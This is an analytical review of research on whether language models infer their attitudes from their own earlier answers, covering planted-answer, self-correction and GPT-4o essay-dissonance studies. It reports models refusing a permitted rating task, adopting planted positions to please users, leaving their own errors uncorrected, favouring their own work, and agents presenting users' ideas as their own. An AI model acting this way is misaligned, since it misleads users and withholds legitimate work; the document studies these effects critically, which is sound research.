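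Suppose K makes the model 75% sure of b, which is odds of 3 to 1. If the model treats its own answer as independent evidence that is 75% reliable, it multiplies the odds by 3 again, to 9 to 1, or 90%. If it sees the answer twice and counts it both times, the odds reach 27 to 1, or 96%. Its confidence rises because it has counted K two or three times, without learning anything new about the city.

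Double counting of this kind can raise a model's confidence by at most 15 points, whatever its starting level. Gemma's confidence rose by 21 points on average. If Gemma does treat its first answer as separate evidence, then either it often gives that answer more weight than its current knowledge, or something else, such as copying, adds to the effect.

A model can have better reasons to trust its earlier answer. If the software has discarded o1-preview's reasoning by the second turn, the answer is all that remains of it, so it makes sense for the model to give that answer some weight. Even without written reasoning, a model may reach slightly different conclusions when the prompt changes, so its first answer is a bit like an extra measurement. That would justify a small boost for Gemma, but hardly a 21-point boost with no gain in accuracy.

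The weaker version of Bem's theory avoids double counting because it applies only when internal cues are weak, and someone who cannot consult K learns something from seeing what she chose. Gemma could consult K, since it answered the latitude questions about as confidently on the second turn when its first answer was hidden.

Newer evidence suggests that models trust an answer more when it appears in their own turn, even if they never chose it. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, took four-option questions and presented each option as the answer, either in the assistant turn or in the user's message. They then asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. Six open models were more confident in answers in the assistant turn, by 16 to 27 points on average, depending on the measure of confidence. GPT-5.2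 was also more confident in them, by 8 to 22 points.

Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average total was between 135% and 243% when the answers came from the user, and between 198% and 315% when they appeared to be the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose that the model implicitly assumes it must have been confident in an answer, or it would have given a different one. That is very close to Bem's inference, but the model hadn't given these answers; the researchers had chosen them. Their experiment does not test this explanation directly. In at least one version, the wording also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer", which may account for part of the gap.

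## Whether it matters that the earlier words are the model's own

Gemma tended to keep an answer it could see, but this tendency disappeared when the user attributed the answer to another model. An effect of the answer's content alone would have remained, because it doesn't depend on who wrote the answer. Bem's theory is about inferring beliefs from one's own behavior, so it also requires an effect of authorship.

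Suppose a model adopts a position in 60% of cases when the position appears to be its own, and in 35% when it appears to be someone else's. The authorship effect is then 25 percentage points. This gap would not prove Bem right, since a learned habit of standing by one's words could also produce it. If there were no gap, there would be no sign that the model infers anything from having stated the position itself.

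### A planted moral judgment

Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, looked for the effect in 78 moral dilemmas, which have no correct answer. In one, a hospital short of beds must decide which patient to treat first, a young adult or a middle-aged parent of three. Eight models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the first option) to 7 (strongly prefer the second).

Wang and Koch first recorded the probability each model gave to each rating in a fresh context. They then asked again, adding a line that reported a rating other than the most probable one as an earlier answer. If the most probable rating was 5, the line might be "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3." Other versions replaced "your" with "the user's" or "another AI assistant's". The planted rating always had some probability in the fresh context, though sometimes as little as one in ten thousand.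 They counted a model as adopting the planted rating if that rating was now more probable than the one that had originally been most probable.

| Model | Adopted as its own earlier answer | Adopted as the user's | Adopted as another AI's | Gap between own and other AI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% | 74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% | 31 |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% | 39 |
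| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% | 27 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% | 12 |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% | 5 |

All eight models adopted a position more often when it was presented as their own than when it was presented as another AI's. The gap was 31 to 74 points in the first three models and 5 to 27 in the other five, which Wang and Koch describe as newer. They note that the smaller gap is consistent with developers' efforts to make models less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. However, the two groups don't divide cleanly by age. Phi-4 is one of the five, but it came out before DeepSeek-V3.2, and the same paper elsewhere groups it with the older models.

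Other prompts could still sway the models with small gaps. When Wang and Koch replaced the report of an earlier answer with "Consider position 3 on the scale and evaluate it carefully", GPT-5.4 adopted the position in 85% of cases and Phi-4 in 97%. Literally, this line only asks the model to think about the position, but the models apparently took it as a hint about which answer the user wanted. When the prompt said more vaguely that some people had suggested the position might be reasonable, GPT-5.4 adopted it only 7% of the time.

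Bem's theory also predicts that a planted answer will have less influence on a model that already has a firm view. The results on this are mixed. In DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-2.5, the planted rating gained less probability on dilemmas where the model had been surer of its first answer. In GPT-4o it gained more, and four other models showed no clear relation. (This analysis combined all the versions of the planted line, including the ones that did not mention the model's own past, so it tests the prediction only loosely.)

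### Believing oneself or believing the user

GPT-4o's supposed earlier answer appeared only as a report in the user's message, not in an assistant turn, and it had nothing to check the report against. The model may have inferred its view from its own past answer, but it may also have relied on the user's word and given the answer the user seemed to expect.

A tendency to agree with the user does not explain the results. If it did, the user's own earlier answer should have had the most influence, but in no model did it have more than the answer attributed to the model. However, the line about the user's answer appears in the user's message and refers to "the user" in the third person, so a model might not identify "the user" as the person it is talking to.

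The small effects are also hard to interpret because GPT-5.4 may draw no conclusions from its past answers, or it may not believe what the user says about them. It would have reason to doubt the user, since Wang and Koch planted ratings that the model did not favour. Putting the rating in a real assistant turn could remove much of this uncertainty.

### The word "your"

The line about the model's own earlier answer contains both an instruction ("Note that") and a claim of ownership ("your"). To find out which mattered, Wang and Koch varied the two separately, using four models and 20 of the dilemmas. The version with neither was "An earlier response to this question was: 3."

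GPT-4o adopted the planted position in 81% of cases with both phrases, 24% with only "your", 13% with only "Note that" and 11% with neither. For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" alone had about as much effect as both phrases (36% and 33%, compared with 10% for neither). The wording made little difference to GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4-mini.

Wang and Koch conclude that the effect depends on the word "your". In their combined data from the four models, removing "your" clearly lowered adoption, while removing "Note that" did not. But removing "Note that" had its largest effect in GPT-4o, where it cut adoption by 56 points. The combined data give this result little weight because they include only 31 trials of GPT-4o with both phrases, compared with 120 in most of the other conditions. Adoption in GPT-4o seems to have required both a claim about the model's past and a sign that the user wanted it to act on that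 claim, so trust in the user is a serious alternative explanation. Qwen-3.7-Max is better evidence for an authorship effect, because a single possessive more than tripled its adoption rate.

The version with neither phrase also explains the small gap in GPT-5.4-mini. On these 20 dilemmas, that model adopted 19% of positions presented as its own, 23% of those with no stated author and 8% of those presented as another AI's. Presenting a position as the model's own therefore didn't make the model more likely to adopt it, and the gap came from discounting the other AI's positions. Comparing only "your" with "another AI assistant's" would have made this look like an effect of the model's own authorship.

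### After a counterargument

In a second stage, Wang and Koch took the cases in which a model had adopted the planted position and gave the model a short argument for its original favourite. They then counted how often it still preferred the planted position.

| Model | Still preferred the planted position |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 29% |
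| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31% |
| Phi-4 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 86% |

Wang and Koch say that the models defended these positions because they had committed to them a round earlier. But the second stage was a separate request that did not include the model's first reply. It repeated the planted line, so a model that had read "your previous answer" in the first stage read it again just before the counterargument. The percentages therefore show how often the repeated line outweighed the argument. To measure how long a commitment lasts, the researchers would have to keep the model's first reply in the context window and leave out the planted line.

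The supposed author made no detectable difference at this stage. GPT-4o kept about 24% of the positions it had adopted, whether they were attributed to itself, the user or another AI. This is probably weak evidence against Bem, whose theory implies that a view a model takes to be its own should be harder to dislodge. GPT-4o had adopted another AI's position in only 17% of cases, presumably the ones it was most inclined to accept, so the three groups were probably too different for a fair comparison.

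### The same error in a different turn

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) used the chat format to mark whose words were whose, so no user had to tell the model who had said what. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, and let the model continue. When the user wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, one model said this was incorrect and answered 2. When the model's own reply began with "The answer is 3.", it ended the reply there without correcting the error.

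Tsui ran this test on 14 open models that do not reason before answering. The errors came from three sets of tasks: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths problems into which GPT-4.1 had inserted a mistake, and 448 harder problems with mistakes that a language model had actually made. The table shows how often, on average, the models reached the right answer.

| Where the error stood | Trivial questions | School maths | Harder maths |
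|---|---|---|---|
| In the user's message | 91% | 88% | 62% |
| In the model's own turn | 50% | 18% | 20% |
| In the model's own turn, followed by "However" | 90% | 60% | 44% |
| In the model's own turn, followed by "Wait" | 96% | 80% | 50% |

Tsui calls the gap between the first two rows the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own turn) / (share corrected in the user's message)

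A value of 0 means the model corrects both equally often, and a value of 1 means it never corrects the error in its own turn. For school maths, the averages in the table give 1 − 18/88, or about 0.8. The blind spot averaged 0.645 over all models and tasks. It was 0.414 in Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models for which outsiders can write the start of a reply.

Planted errors exaggerate how often it matters in practice that the earlier words are the model's own. Tsui also collected errors that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models corrected only 4% to 11% of them. They may not have known enough to correct the rest, whether the errors appeared in their own output or in a user's message.

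### Why the model lets the error stand

Moving the error between the user's message and the model's own turn changes both who appears to have made it and what the model has to write next. The result may therefore not be an authorship effect, although it looks like one. When the error is in the user's message, the model starts a new reply, and a user who states an answer is more or less inviting the model to check it. When the error is in the model's own turn, the model continues a reply that already looks finished. Tsui could not separate these differences and claims only an effect of conversational role, not authorship.

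Training data could explain this without involving beliefs. Tsui counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in several datasets that developers use to train chat models. In the ordinary datasets, the typical example contained none. In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other. A model trained on polished answers has had few examples of an assistant contradicting itself halfway through a reply, so it is unlikely to predict that one will.

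The changes that reduced the gap fit this explanation. Adding "Wait" after the error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections, and its blind spot fell by 76%. Over 98% of these examples had nothing to do with maths, so the model had probably learned to correct itself and not just to calculate better. Models that reason before they answer had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-32B recovered from errors in its own turn in 4.5% of cases with reasoning switched off and 89.4% with it on.

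The success of "Wait" is consistent with inference about the speaker. "Wait" appears in the assistant's own turn, and a speaker who says it has probably just noticed a mistake. A model that estimates what the speaker thinks would therefore become less confident that the speaker accepts the answer. But "Wait" may also lead to a correction because corrections often follow it in ordinary text.

Tsui found some evidence that the model's internal representation of the two roles contributes to the gap. He calculated the average difference in a model's internal activity between an error in its own turn and the same error in the user's message, then shifted the activity towards the pattern for the user's message. On school maths, this raised the share of errors that Llama-3.1-8B corrected in its own turn from 2% to 26%, while a random shift of equal size had no effect. The model corrected 65% when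 the errors really were in the user's message. When Tsui made the shift larger, Llama occasionally wrote the header of a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as though the user had made it.

"Wait" hardly changed the models' activity along this direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism. At least two mechanisms therefore affect whether a model corrects the text in its own turn, and only one of them depends much on whose turn the text is in.

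### Stated and implied authorship

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models rated the same work more favourably when it appeared in their own turn, while an explicit statement of authorship had little effect. This agrees with Tsui's result and with Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models trust an answer more when it appears in an assistant turn. It is harder to reconcile with the result for "your", an explicit statement of authorship in the user's message that raised GPT-4o's adoption of a planted position from 13% to 81%.

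The results may conflict partly because the models had different amounts of other evidence. In Wang and Koch's experiment, the planted line gave a number with no reasons, so its supposed source was nearly all the model learned from it. A model that is rating a piece of work can examine the work itself, so the author's name adds less. Bem's formula can explain this, because it gives an act less weight when other evidence is strong. But it can't explain why implying the author, through the turn the work appears in, influences ratings more than stating the author does.

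The conflict is also narrower than it seems, because "your" hardly affected GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.4-mini. Explicit labels have had varied effects in other research. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), attributing a statement to a person or to a language model changed other models' average agreement with it by less than one percentage point. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that authorship labels raised models' ratings of the novelty of research proposals but lowered their ratings of feasibility. If a study averaged such ratings, the increases and decreases could cancel out and leave almost no effect, even if the labels had influenced every rating.

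In debates between models, labels naming who gave each answer seem to matter more. *When Identity Skews Debate* (2025) finds that models may stick too firmly to their own earlier answers or defer too readily to those of others, and recommends removing the labels from the transcript. Removing them is also a useful experimental control, because if a model treats its own answer and a rival's differently only when the labels are present, the quality of the answers cannot explain the difference.

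Telling a model that it wrote a text may also affect it differently from placing the text in an assistant turn. The model has to interpret the statement "you wrote this" and may doubt it, whereas training has taught it how to continue text that follows an assistant label. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) describes an internal marker, called a self-index, that distinguishes a model's own messages from everyone else's. When the researchers copied this marker onto a user's message, models claimed to have written the message. Twelve of the models had no such marker, so the influence of an assistant turn may well differ between models.

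If models infer their attitudes as Bem described, it should not matter how they come to know that an answer is theirs. Someone who hears from a reliable friend what she said last night can draw the same conclusion as someone who remembers saying it. Credibly telling a model that it wrote an answer should therefore shift its later answer in the same direction as putting the earlier answer in the assistant turn. If only the assistant turn has an effect, a simpler explanation is that the model has learned habits about how assistants continue their replies. If only the statement has an effect, the model may just be going along with the user.

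To run such a test, researchers also need to know which ideas a model treats as its own, and this can change during a conversation. In *XYEval* (2026), users gave agents misleading advice about the task. The agents then presented ideas in the first person, with phrases such as "I think", more than twice as often, and they frequently offered the user's suggestion as their own hypothesis without crediting the user. Such phrases may be only a manner of speaking, but they put the user's idea in an assistant turn, where the agent can use it in every later reply as evidence of what it believes.

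## Attitude shifts after writing an essay, and the effect of free choice

A planted answer is an imperfect test of Bem's theory, because the model never gave it. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) instead asked GPT-4o to write an essay praising or criticising Vladimir Putin, then to evaluate him. Its ratings of Putin moved towards the essay's position, and moved further if the researchers had told it that it was free to choose which kind of essay to write. A content effect could explain the basic shift, but it less easily explains why free choice should matter. Lehr and colleagues take the effect of free choice as a sign that GPT-4o has something like a self.

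### Two studies of GPT-4o

Study 1 was made up of 150 conversations with GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website in October 2024, with the memory feature switched off. The researchers asked for essays of about 600 words, supposedly as material for a future study. In 50 conversations they said that GPT-4o could "freely choose" whether to present Putin as a good or a bad leader, but that they already had some essays against him and needed more in his favour. In another 50 they offered the same choice, but said they already had some essays in his favour and needed more against him. In the last 50, the control group, GPT-4o wrote about the normal distribution.

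The researchers then gave GPT-4o what they called an unrelated task, which was to rate Putin from 1 to 7 on his leadership, his effect on Russia, his economic policies and his vision. They told it to give its "true perceptions" and not base its answers on the essay, because it might otherwise assume that they liked Putin and try to please them. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so GPT-4o could see its essay but not its other ratings.

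GPT-4o sometimes gave a number that didn't match its wording. For example, it might place Putin between slightly and somewhat bad, which is 2.5 on the scale, but write 3.5. The researchers scored both and averaged them, combined the scores for the four questions, and rescaled the results to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over all conversations. The average was 1.04 after pro-Putin essays, 0.00 after essays on the normal distribution, and −1.03 after anti-Putin essays.

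The results of an earlier pilot are easier to interpret because it used a single question on the original scale. GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 4.0 on average after a control essay, 5.1 after a favourable essay and 2.1 after an unfavourable one.

Study 2 had 900 conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. Half used the free-choice wording. In the other half, the researchers told GPT-4o that it "must" write a particular kind of essay and ended with a line such as "I insist you write a positive essay about Putin." They also used both wordings when asking for the control essays, which were about the normal distribution, so each wording had its own control group.

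| Essay | Mean rating when commanded (standard deviation) | Mean rating with free choice (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| For Putin | 0.846 (0.407) | 1.241 (0.397) |
| On the normal distribution | −0.100 (0.528) | 0.005 (0.497) |
| Against Putin | −0.913 (0.654) | −1.081 (0.678) |

We can measure how far an essay moved the ratings by subtracting the control mean in the same column. A commanded pro-Putin essay raised his rating by 0.846 − (−0.100) = 0.946, and a freely chosen one raised it by 1.241 − 0.005 = 1.236, so free choice added 0.290 to the increase. A commanded anti-Putin essay lowered his rating by 0.813 and a freely chosen one by 1.086, so free choice added 0.273 to the drop.

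The standard deviations imply 95% intervals of about 0.14 to 0.44 for the first addition and 0.08 to 0.46 for the second, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But most of the shift also occurred without free choice. When GPT-4o was commanded to write the essay, its attitude shifted 77% as far as it did with free choice after essays for Putin, and 75% as far after essays against him.

Comparing the two columns directly makes the effect of choice look larger after essays for Putin than after essays against him. With free choice, ratings were 0.395 higher after essays for him, but only 0.168 lower after essays against him. The control groups account for this difference, because ratings of Putin were about 0.1 higher with the free-choice wording even when the essay was about statistics. That increase inflates the effect of choice after essays for Putin and partly hides it after essays against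 him.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025), Lehr accepts that praise for Putin in the context window should lead to more praise later. But according to the article, this cannot account for the "much larger effects" that appeared when GPT-4o had a sense of agency. By the calculation above, they were about a third larger.

### Why the effect sizes look so large

Lehr and colleagues report that ratings after favourable and unfavourable essays differed by 4.2 standard deviations with free choice and 3.2 without. They call these effects enormous and say research on people does not find effects this large. The comparison is misleading because the standard deviation measures different things in the two kinds of study.

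In an experiment on people, the standard deviation of the ratings mostly reflects how much people differ from each other. In the multilab replication, a shift of about half a point on a nine-point scale was only 0.26 standard deviations because students' opinions varied widely. GPT-4o's ratings come from one set of weights and differ mainly because of random sampling. In the pilot on Putin's leadership, their standard deviation was about half a point or less in each condition, so a half-point shift would have been about one standard deviation or more.

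In two other pilots, GPT-4o's ratings varied so little that the measure behaved strangely. In one, the model rated Putin's leadership style exactly 2 in all 50 conversations after a freely chosen unfavourable essay, and the gap from the favourable condition was 10.4 standard deviations. In the other, its ratings of Egypt's president, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, did not vary at all in two conditions. The means were one point apart, but the gap could not be expressed in standard deviations because that would mean dividing by zero. Lowering the sampling temperature would usually shrink the spread too, which would enlarge the effect size even if the essay changed the average rating no more than before.

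The 900 conversations are also more like interviewing one person 900 times, with their memory erased after each interview, than like interviewing 900 people. The small P-values are good evidence that GPT-4o would behave the same way again with the same prompts, but not that another model, or even GPT-4o with different wording, would.

### Whether the freely chosen essays were better

GPT-4o might have changed its attitude more after freely chosen essays because those essays were better. To check this, Lehr and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin. Claude rated how good a leader the writer seemed to think Putin was, how positively the essay portrayed him, how clear the essay was, and how much it would satisfy a reader who already agreed. The researchers had wanted to ask how persuasive each essay was, but in an early test Claude consistently refused to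 rate favourable essays as persuasive.

The differences were small. Freely chosen essays portrayed Putin slightly more positively than commanded essays of the same kind, averaging 6.41 versus 6.28 for favourable essays and 1.14 versus 1.04 for unfavourable ones. Although the freely chosen attacks were a little milder, GPT-4o rated Putin lower after writing them than after writing the commanded ones, which counts against the alternative explanation. When the researchers adjusted for all four of Claude's scores, the effect of choice on the gap in ratings between favourable and unfavourable essays fell only from 0.563 to 0.528.

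This makes a large difference in quality unlikely, but Claude's average clarity scores ranged only from 6.87 to 6.97 out of 7, so that scale could barely separate one essay from another. None of the scores measured how much an essay's arguments would move GPT-4o. A stronger check would put the same essay after both prompts and compare the ratings, so that essay quality could not differ.

### Pilots and other models

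Lehr and colleagues ran twelve pilots and report that most supported their findings. The table shows six of the twelve. Each gap is the mean rating after favourable essays minus the mean after unfavourable ones, on the seven-point scale.

| What GPT-4o rated | Conversations per essay condition | Gap when commanded | Gap with free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin's leadership | 50 | 2.36 | 3.04 |
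| Putin's vision | 50 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| Putin's leadership style | 50 | 3.14 | 3.26 |
| Xi Jinping's leadership | 20 | 2.18 | 2.35 |
| Xi's leadership, with an added question about choice | 20 | 1.03 | 1.95 |
| Sisi's leadership, with an added question about choice | 15 | 2.00 | 2.67 |

The gap was wider with free choice every time, but the difference was so small for Putin's leadership style, and in the first test with Xi, that Lehr and colleagues call those results inconclusive. They suspected that OpenAI had updated GPT-4o in the meantime. ChatGPT's memory feature was also still on in the leadership-style pilot, and GPT-4o saved a memory in every control conversation with free choice and in none with a command.

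To strengthen the manipulation, the researchers then asked GPT-4o, after it had written the essay, to acknowledge in ten words or fewer that it had or had not been free to choose what to write. With this step, the effect of choice became clear even in small samples. They left the step out of the main studies and preregistered the design of Study 2, so they could not have produced its result by picking the most favourable pilot.

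GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may well shift less after writing an essay, as GPT-5.4 did when given Wang and Koch's planted ratings. But a newer model that discounts a user's report about its past could still be influenced by an essay it wrote itself.

Some research on "cognitive dissonance" in other models doesn't help here, because it uses the term for something else. Kundu and Goswami (2025), in *AI Through the Human Lens*, gave Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 scenarios designed to provoke conflicting answers. A larger Llama model then scored the replies for contradiction, internal consistency, complexity of rationalisation and sensitivity to context. Kundu and Goswami found contradictions accompanied by a lot of rationalisation. But they did not measure an attitude after the model had argued for a position, and they did not vary choice. (Their total score is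 also hard to interpret. A high total is supposed to mean more dissonance, yet a consistent reply earns more points on one of the scales that make it up.)

### The critics' experiment and the reply

The same journal, *PNAS*, published a critical letter by Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*. They reran Study 1 three times. In each rerun, either the model wrote the essay, as before, or the user supplied it in a message. One rerun used the chat website and another used the programming interface. In the last, they put the whole conversation into a single message, with tags marking each part as the model's or the user's. The ratings moved towards the essay every time, whoever had written it.

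This is good evidence that an essay's content can influence a model that did not write it, so the shift in Study 1 could be explained without dissonance or self-perception. But it does not rule out an additional effect of authorship, because Cummins and colleagues base their argument on a shift appearing in every condition, not on how large the shift was in each.

A user who supplies a 600-word essay praising Putin may well admire him, and a model that tends to agree with users might also raise its rating of him for that reason. Similar shifts in the two conditions could therefore have partly different causes.

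Role labels enter the context window along with the text and can change a model's response, as Tsui showed by planting errors. Cummins and colleagues are right that all the text enters one context window, but they go too far when they deny that a model meaningfully distinguishes text it generated from text the user provided.

Cummins and colleagues' objection to the term "context window effect" is more convincing. Lehr and colleagues use the term for the tendency of positive text to lead to more positive text, and argue that such an effect would not depend on choice. Cummins and colleagues reply that the context window is a fact about how the model works, not a rival hypothesis. All of GPT-4o's information about its supposed freedom came from the prompt, which was in the context window along with the essay. An effect of choice can therefore show that more than the essay's tone mattered, but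 not that anything outside the context window was involved.

They did not vary choice in their own experiments. They base their criticism of that part of the study on other research in which small changes to a prompt, even to its formatting, greatly altered a model's output. They argue that Lehr and colleagues have not shown that the effect of choice is any different.

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answer in *Reply to Cummins et al* that they never attributed sentience to GPT-4o and claimed only that it mimics human dissonance. They also offer new data, which they say "invalidate" the critics' claim about the evidence. Data could do this by showing that the model's attitudes shift more after essays it wrote itself than after essays it did not write. That result would establish an authorship effect but would not explain why choice mattered.

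### Differences in wording

The effect of choice might come from some other difference between the two prompts. A commanding prompt includes "must" and "I insist" and asks for one side only, while a free-choice prompt mentions both sides twice and explains which essays the researchers need. Lehr and colleagues tested only one pair of wordings in Study 2, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

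Simple priming, in which positive words in a prompt lead to positive ratings, would predict the opposite result. The commanding prompt for a favourable essay contains the request three times in slightly different words, while the free-choice prompt is more balanced. Obedience to the user does not explain the result either, since an insistent user shows more clearly what they want.

The wording could also have a subtler effect. People usually insist when they expect resistance, so "I insist" may suggest that an assistant would be reluctant to write the essay. GPT-4o might then treat the essay as separate from its own view, even if free choice itself makes no difference. The control groups cannot correct for this effect, because insisting on an essay about statistics does not suggest the same reluctance.

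If the effect depends on such details, rewording the prompts should change it a lot and might even reverse it, but if GPT-4o responds to the choice itself, the effect should survive most rewordings. The pilots are slight evidence that GPT-4o responds to the choice itself, since free choice widened the gap for three leaders and with somewhat different prompts. But GPT-4o can be extremely sensitive to phrasing, as Wang and Koch found when they removed the words "Note that".

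### Discounting a commanded essay

GPT-4o may have made the kind of inference that Bem described, treating a freely chosen essay as evidence of its opinion of Putin and discounting a commanded one. This predicts the larger shift with free choice. It cannot explain most of the shift under command, because an essay that GPT-4o had to write should be almost no evidence of its opinion. The essay's content could have caused that shift, and discounting could explain why the shift was larger with free choice.

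The pilots with Xi weakly support this explanation. When a question about choice was added to strengthen the manipulation, the gap after freely chosen essays fell slightly, from 2.35 to 1.95 points, while the gap after commanded essays fell by more than half, from 2.18 to 1.03. The difference between the two conditions grew mainly because commanded essays had less influence once GPT-4o had acknowledged that it had no choice.

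Random sampling is very unlikely to explain a drop that large. However, the researchers also changed the rating question slightly, inviting answers between two numbers, and may have been testing a different version of GPT-4o by then. The result also has a simpler possible explanation. After GPT-4o has written that it did not choose to praise Xi, its context window contains a sentence that separates the assistant from the praise. It may have given a rating consistent with that sentence without drawing any conclusion about itself.

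A model trained to predict text can have good reason to discount an essay written on instructions. If an assistant in a transcript praises Putin without having to, it is more likely to praise him again than one that was ordered to. Lehr and colleagues, however, present sensitivity to choice as an irrational human trait, and Banaji, one of the study's authors, says in the Gazette that a machine "should not care" whether it acted freely or on instructions. Still, giving the choice much weight would be unreasonable here, because the researchers said which essay they needed and GPT-4o nearly always wrote it in both conditions.

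This also weakens the argument that an effect of choice points to a self. Lehr and colleagues reason that choice can only matter if there is an agent, at least as a point of reference. But the students who listened to Bem's recording also took circumstances into account when judging a stranger, and a model could do the same with the assistant in its transcript.

### An analogue of dissonance

The preprint's title described GPT-4o's behaviour as "cognitive consistency", while the title of Lehr and colleagues' *PNAS* paper calls it "cognitive dissonance". Festinger's theory requires more than consistency, because it holds that discomfort drives the change. The corresponding process in a model would not have to involve feelings, but it would need an internal state that registers the conflict and subsides when the rating changes. Lehr and colleagues measured only ratings, so their data can't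 show whether GPT-4o has such a state.

Dissonance theory also predicts that choice should matter most when an essay contradicts what the writer already thinks. The pilot on Putin's vision fits this prediction. After control essays, GPT-4o rated him about 5.8, close to "somewhat visionary", so only the unfavourable essays contradicted its view. Free choice increased the effect of unfavourable essays by 0.45 points and that of favourable essays by only 0.07. But ratings after favourable essays had little room to rise, since GPT-4o nearly always answered 6.

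The pilot on Putin's leadership does not have this problem, but its results fit dissonance theory less well. GPT-4o initially rated his leadership 4, neither good nor bad, so neither essay contradicted its view more than the other. Free choice increased the effect of unfavourable essays by 0.77 points but did not change the effect of favourable ones. In Study 2, free choice increased the effects of both kinds of essay by about the same amount. Dissonance theory does not predict the imbalance in the pilot or its disappearance in Study 2.

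It is also doubtful that an effect of choice indicates human-like dissonance, because the multilab replication found no such effect in people. Lehr and colleagues describe GPT-4o's large shift when it had no choice as atypical of humans, but that shift may be closer to human behaviour than the effect of choice is.

### Imitating a pattern in human text

Lehr and colleagues think the behaviour is most likely "a kind of emergent mimicry" that GPT-4o acquired from human writing. This is compatible with the other explanations, because it concerns where the pattern comes from, not how the model applies it. GPT-4o could have learned to discount commanded acts by training on text written by people who do so.

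GPT-4o could have learned the pattern from ordinary writing, where people tend to defend positions they chose freely and disown those forced on them. Or it could have learned it from descriptions of Festinger's experiment and its successors, which are common and very probably appeared many times in its training data. Lehr and colleagues modelled their free-choice prompt on those experiments, so GPT-4o may have matched the prompt to those descriptions and produced the result that textbooks report.

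Lehr tells the Gazette that dissonance "isn't known to be embedded in language" as biases against groups are. That is a reason to doubt that a model would absorb it from everyday language, but a model could still learn it from textbooks, which explain it directly. Disguising the task so that it no longer resembles a famous experiment could show which source GPT-4o learned from. The effect of choice should shrink if GPT-4o was reproducing textbook results, and change much less if it learned from ordinary writing.

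The effect of choice on GPT-4o was closer to the textbook account than to the results from students in the multilab replication. This slightly favours the idea that GPT-4o had learned what psychologists say about people. But the comparison is rough, because the students were firmly opposed to higher fees, while GPT-4o's ratings of Putin changed easily. The textbook account also predicts little attitude change without choice, so imitating it could explain only the extra shift that came with choice.

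### Simulated people that follow a theory

All these explanations are inferred from behaviour. Matyas and colleagues instead started with the process, building simulated people to follow particular theories of attitude change and checking whether the classic results appeared. The simulations ran on Gemma 2, a small model from Google. Before each act, a simulated person went through a fixed series of steps, and the results were added to the text the model used to predict what that person would do.

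The steps in the Festinger agent list the character's attitudes and beliefs and look for contradictions. If there is a serious one, the model proposes three ways to resolve it, and the agent adds the most plausible to its memory. In one example, Priya finds a peg-turning task boring but agrees, for $5, to tell the next participant, Bob, that she enjoyed it. The agent resolves the conflict by deciding that $5 is a reasonable amount for a quick favour. (This leaves her opinion of the pegs untouched.)

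Another agent follows Elliot Aronson, a psychologist who held that dissonance arises only when an act threatens a person's view of themselves as moral or competent. The Bem agent answers three questions instead of looking for contradictions: what kind of person it is, what kind of situation this is, and what a person like itself would do in such a situation. A plain version of Gemma 2 played the same characters without any of these steps.

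The table shows each version's rating of how enjoyable the peg task was, from −5 to +5, with 50 simulations in each condition. The small and large payments were $1 and $20 in 1959, and $5 and $200 in the simulation.

| Payment for praising the task | Students in 1959 | Festinger agent | Aronson agent | Bem agent | Plain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.35 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.15 |
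| Large | −0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 | −0.02 | 1.33 |
| None, and no request to praise it | −0.45 | 0.22 | −0.81 | −0.46 | 0.40 |

All the agents built on a theory rated the task as more enjoyable after the small payment than after the large one, as the students had. They also reproduced two other classic results. After a hard choice between two products, they raised their rating of the one they picked by 1.2 to 1.6 points on an eight-point scale. When an experimenter told them they would have to eat an earthworm and later let them choose to measure it instead, 60% to 86% still chose to eat it. The plain model raised its product rating by only 0.2 points and never chose to eat the worm.

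Matyas and colleagues conclude that the plain model showed no attitude change in any condition, but the table doesn't quite support this. Its enjoyment ratings were 0.75 to 0.93 points higher when the character had agreed to praise the task for money than when it had not. What was missing was a higher rating for the smaller payment. That is how a content effect would look, with the praise influencing the later rating whatever the reason for it. Most of GPT-4o's shift was similar, since it occurred even under command. (Being paid may also have made the afternoon seem more enjoyable, so this is only one reading.)

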